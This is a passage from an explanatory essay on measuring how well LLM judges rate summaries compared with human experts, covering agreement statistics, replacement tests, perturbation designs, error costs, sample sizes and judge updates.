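Mistral agrees with the experts more than they agree with each other only on the summaries they disputed, and much less on the ones they were sure about. When all the summaries are combined, it seems nearly as good as an expert. Elangovan and colleagues get the same pattern in a simulation with a judge that picks labels at random. When two people disagree, a third label can't agree with them any less than they agree with each other.

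The gap in the second row is partly an artefact, since the researchers selected only the unanimous cases, which made the experts' alpha 1.00. The judges also ranked those cases better than the full set, with Mistral's Spearman correlation with the experts, for example, rising from 0.56 to 0.62. Mistral's alpha probably fell because it gave no summary a 1 and almost none a 5, while the experts agreed most at those two ends of the scale. The results are still a good reason to report clear and disputed cases separately.

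Elangovan and colleagues also point out that agreement statistics assume raters make random mistakes, whereas an LLM tends to repeat its mistakes.

### What a replacement test licenses

The alternative annotator test by Calderon and colleagues, described above, is used to decide if an LLM can replace human raters. It compares how close the LLM and the person it would replace each come to the other raters. A paired t-test checks whether the gap between their success rates is reliably smaller than an allowance of 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained annotators or 0.1 for crowdworkers. Because the test repeats this for every rater, it corrects for the number of comparisons.

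Suppose the LLM is closer on 25 of 100 summaries, the expert is closer on 30, and they tie on 45. If ties count as successes for both, the success rates are 0.70 for the LLM and 0.75 for the expert, a difference of 0.05. With an allowance of 0.2, the t statistic is about −2.0 and the p-value is about 0.02, so the LLM beats this expert if the result remains significant after the correction. With an allowance of 0.1, t is only −0.7 and the LLM does not beat the expert.

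Calderon and colleagues recommend testing the LLM on 50 to 100 texts. Passing their test justifies using the LLM in place of another rater of the same kind, on the same task and similar texts, but doesn't show that the LLM finds errors. They prove that, by their measure, the ideal judge of numerical ratings returns the average of the human scores. If all three experts overlook the name David Marshall and give the summary a 5, the ideal judge also gives it a 5.

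Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, developed a successor that works even when different people rated different texts. It repeatedly draws three human ratings per text, replaces one with the LLM's, and compares alpha before and after. The LLM passes if alpha reliably falls by less than a tenth of the humans' disagreement, which is 1 minus their alpha. On SummEval the experts' alpha is 0.60, so the allowance is 0.04. Here are five of the 11 judges, each with its best prompt:

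| Judge | Alpha with one expert replaced | New test | Experts beaten in the older test (allowance 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.65 | Pass | 3 of 3 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.61 | Pass | 2 of 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.56 | Fail | 1 of 3 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.56 | Fail | 3 of 3 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.51 | Fail | 3 of 3 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro's result is a clear advance, since the best judge of 2024 failed the older test with this allowance. Replacing an expert with Gemini even raised the panel's agreement. But four of the 11 judges, all small open-weight models, pass the older test and fail the new one. The older test probably favours them, as it favoured Mistral earlier, because SummEval's ratings are imbalanced. Alpha corrects for this imbalance.

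Neither test can detect errors that the LLM and the human raters share. Omar and colleagues also simulated humans who habitually made a mistake that the LLM did not. LLMs that were better than these humans agreed with them less, and so passed the new test 91% of the time, compared with 98% in the basic simulation.

### Same texts, same instructions

A perturbation test avoids this problem because the right answer doesn't depend on the raters, so the test can measure their mistakes too. A fair version would start with summaries that someone has checked against the articles. Researchers would make one version of each with an error and one with a harmless edit. People and judges would then rate all the versions using the same article, instructions and scale, without knowing which texts had changed or how many. If people see five summaries at a time, as they did for SummEval, the judge should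 as well.

Rating both the original and the altered summary is harder for people than for LLM judges, because a person who has just rated the original may notice that Meadwell has become Marshall, whereas a judge starts afresh with each prompt. Researchers can show each person only one version of a summary and give the other versions to other people. The score drop is then a difference between different people's scores, so researchers have to average over several raters or adjust for how harsh each one is. Alternatively, the same person could rate the second version weeks later, which keeps the comparison within one rater, but they may still remember the first.

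Each rater should also score some unaltered texts twice. The differences between the two scores show how much that rater's scores vary even when the text is the same, which helps to set t, the smallest score drop that counts as a detection or a false alarm.

A fair test of misleading cues would need to show the false expert rating to both people and LLM judges. Other groups of people and judges would see no rating, the experts' real rating, or the false number without a source.

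### When the harsher rater is better

Suppose a harsh judge detects 90% of inserted errors but also marks down 40% of harmless edits, while a human detects 70% and marks down 10%. These figures are invented. Which rater is better depends on the cost of each mistake and on how common errors are:

cost per text = share with errors × miss rate × cost of a miss + share without errors × false-alarm rate × cost of a false alarm

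The table gives the total cost for 1,000 texts if a false alarm costs 1:

| Texts with errors | Cost of a miss | Judge | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 250 | 200 |
| 50% | 3 | 350 | 500 |
| 10% | 3 | 390 | 180 |
| 10% | 20 | 560 | 690 |

When half the texts contain errors, the judge is better if a miss is more than 1.5 times as bad as a false alarm. When a tenth do, a miss has to be more than 13.5 times as bad. A newspaper that checks summaries before publication might consider a miss that much worse, since a false alarm takes an editor a minute and a missed error requires a printed correction, but a developer who uses the scores to rank systems probably wouldn't.

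The judge may also just have a lower threshold, t. Researchers can raise t until the judge's false-alarm rate matches the human's 10%, then compare detection rates. If score drops are normally distributed with equal spread for harmful and harmless edits, the judge in this example would then detect about 60% of the errors, fewer than the human. Researchers with real data don't need that assumption, because they can apply the higher threshold to the scores they already have.

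### How many summaries

The 95% margin of error for a detection rate D measured on n independent texts is about 1.96 × √(D(1 − D)/n). A rate of 70% has a margin of 9 points either way on 100 texts and 4.5 points on 400. With 100 texts, a judge that detects 75% and a person who detects 70% can't reliably be told apart.

Comparing two raters is more precise when both judge the same texts. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) makes this case for two models, and the same logic applies to a person and an LLM judge. Suppose both catch 250 of 400 errors, only the judge catches another 60, only the person catches another 30, and both miss the remaining 60. The judge leads by 7.5 percentage points, with a margin of error of 4.6 points. Ignoring the pairing would widen that margin to 6.1 points, making the lead less certain.

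These formulas assume independent texts, but SummEval's 1,600 summaries come from only 100 articles, with 16 summaries each. If an article is long or confusing, raters may miss errors in many of its summaries. The usual correction is

effective number = number of texts / (1 + (texts per article − 1) × within-article correlation)

With a within-article correlation of 0.1, chosen here for illustration, the 1,600 summaries are equivalent to 1,600 / 2.5, or 640, independent summaries. Adding more summaries of the same 100 articles would never raise this effective sample size above 1,000, so adding new articles helps more than adding new edits. The correlation may be lower for score drops than for scores, because subtracting the original's score removes whatever makes one article's summaries score higher overall.

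Researchers can get a margin of error that allows for this by resampling whole articles. They draw 100 articles at random, allowing repeats, keep all the summaries of each, recalculate the result, and repeat this many times. Narayanan did this for the correlations with SummEval's experts and crowdworkers. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does the same, keeping paraphrases of one question together, and cites a finding that typical LLM evaluations report standard errors 40 to 60% too small.

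Similarly, treating repeated runs as independent observations makes the standard error too small, according to *evalci* (2026), a statistics toolkit for comparing models. Running a judge 20 times on one summary gives a precise score for that summary but little information about other summaries.

Detection rates also vary between people, and a claim about human raters in general has to cover people who weren't in the study. If individual detection rates have a standard deviation of 10 points, using a sample of four people, as in the study by Krishna and colleagues, contributes a standard error of 5 points, no matter how many summaries each person checks.

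### Showing that a judge is no worse

To show that a judge is as good as a person, researchers should decide beforehand how much worse it may be, then check that the whole confidence interval for the difference falls within that limit. Finding no significant difference isn't enough, because a small enough study will rarely find one. Both replacement tests above work this way, but they apply the limit to agreement with people. For robustness, the judge should pass separately on detection and false alarms. Otherwise, a harsh judge could offset its false alarms by catching more errors.

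This takes a large sample. Suppose a judge and a person are equally good, and exactly one of them catches the error in 22.5% of the texts, as in the example above. A study then needs about 560 independent texts with errors to have an 80% chance of showing that the judge is at most 5 percentage points worse. It also needs several hundred texts with harmless edits, and more of both kinds if some texts come from the same article.

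### When the judge model changes

Even a large study's results apply only to the judge it tested. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, from July 2026, examines what happens when a user replaces the judge with a larger or newer one. It tests four Qwen3 models, from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, and four successive MiniMax releases on four datasets, none of which contain summaries. A McNemar test compares each model's verdicts with the next model's on the same items, using only the items that one judge got right and the other got wrong.

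After correction for 18 tests, only two accuracy differences between successive models were significant, both between the smallest Qwen3 model and the next size up. On LLMBar, a set of deliberately misleading comparisons, accuracy rose from 46% to 62% between those two models. None of the MiniMax updates changed accuracy significantly. The releases may still differ, because two judges with the same accuracy can be wrong about different items. A judge's detection rate could likewise stay at 70% after an update even if it now catches negations but misses changed names.

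The study also shows that more votes from one model add little because the model's errors are highly correlated across runs. For the Qwen3 judges on LLMBar, the correlation was 0.94 to 0.97, and five votes raised the smallest model's accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%. By the formula for the effective number of votes, five votes with a correlation of 0.95 are equivalent to 1.04 independent votes.

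Anyone who updates a judge should therefore run it again on the same altered texts. This takes little extra work, because the human ratings can be reused as long as the texts and instructions stay the same.
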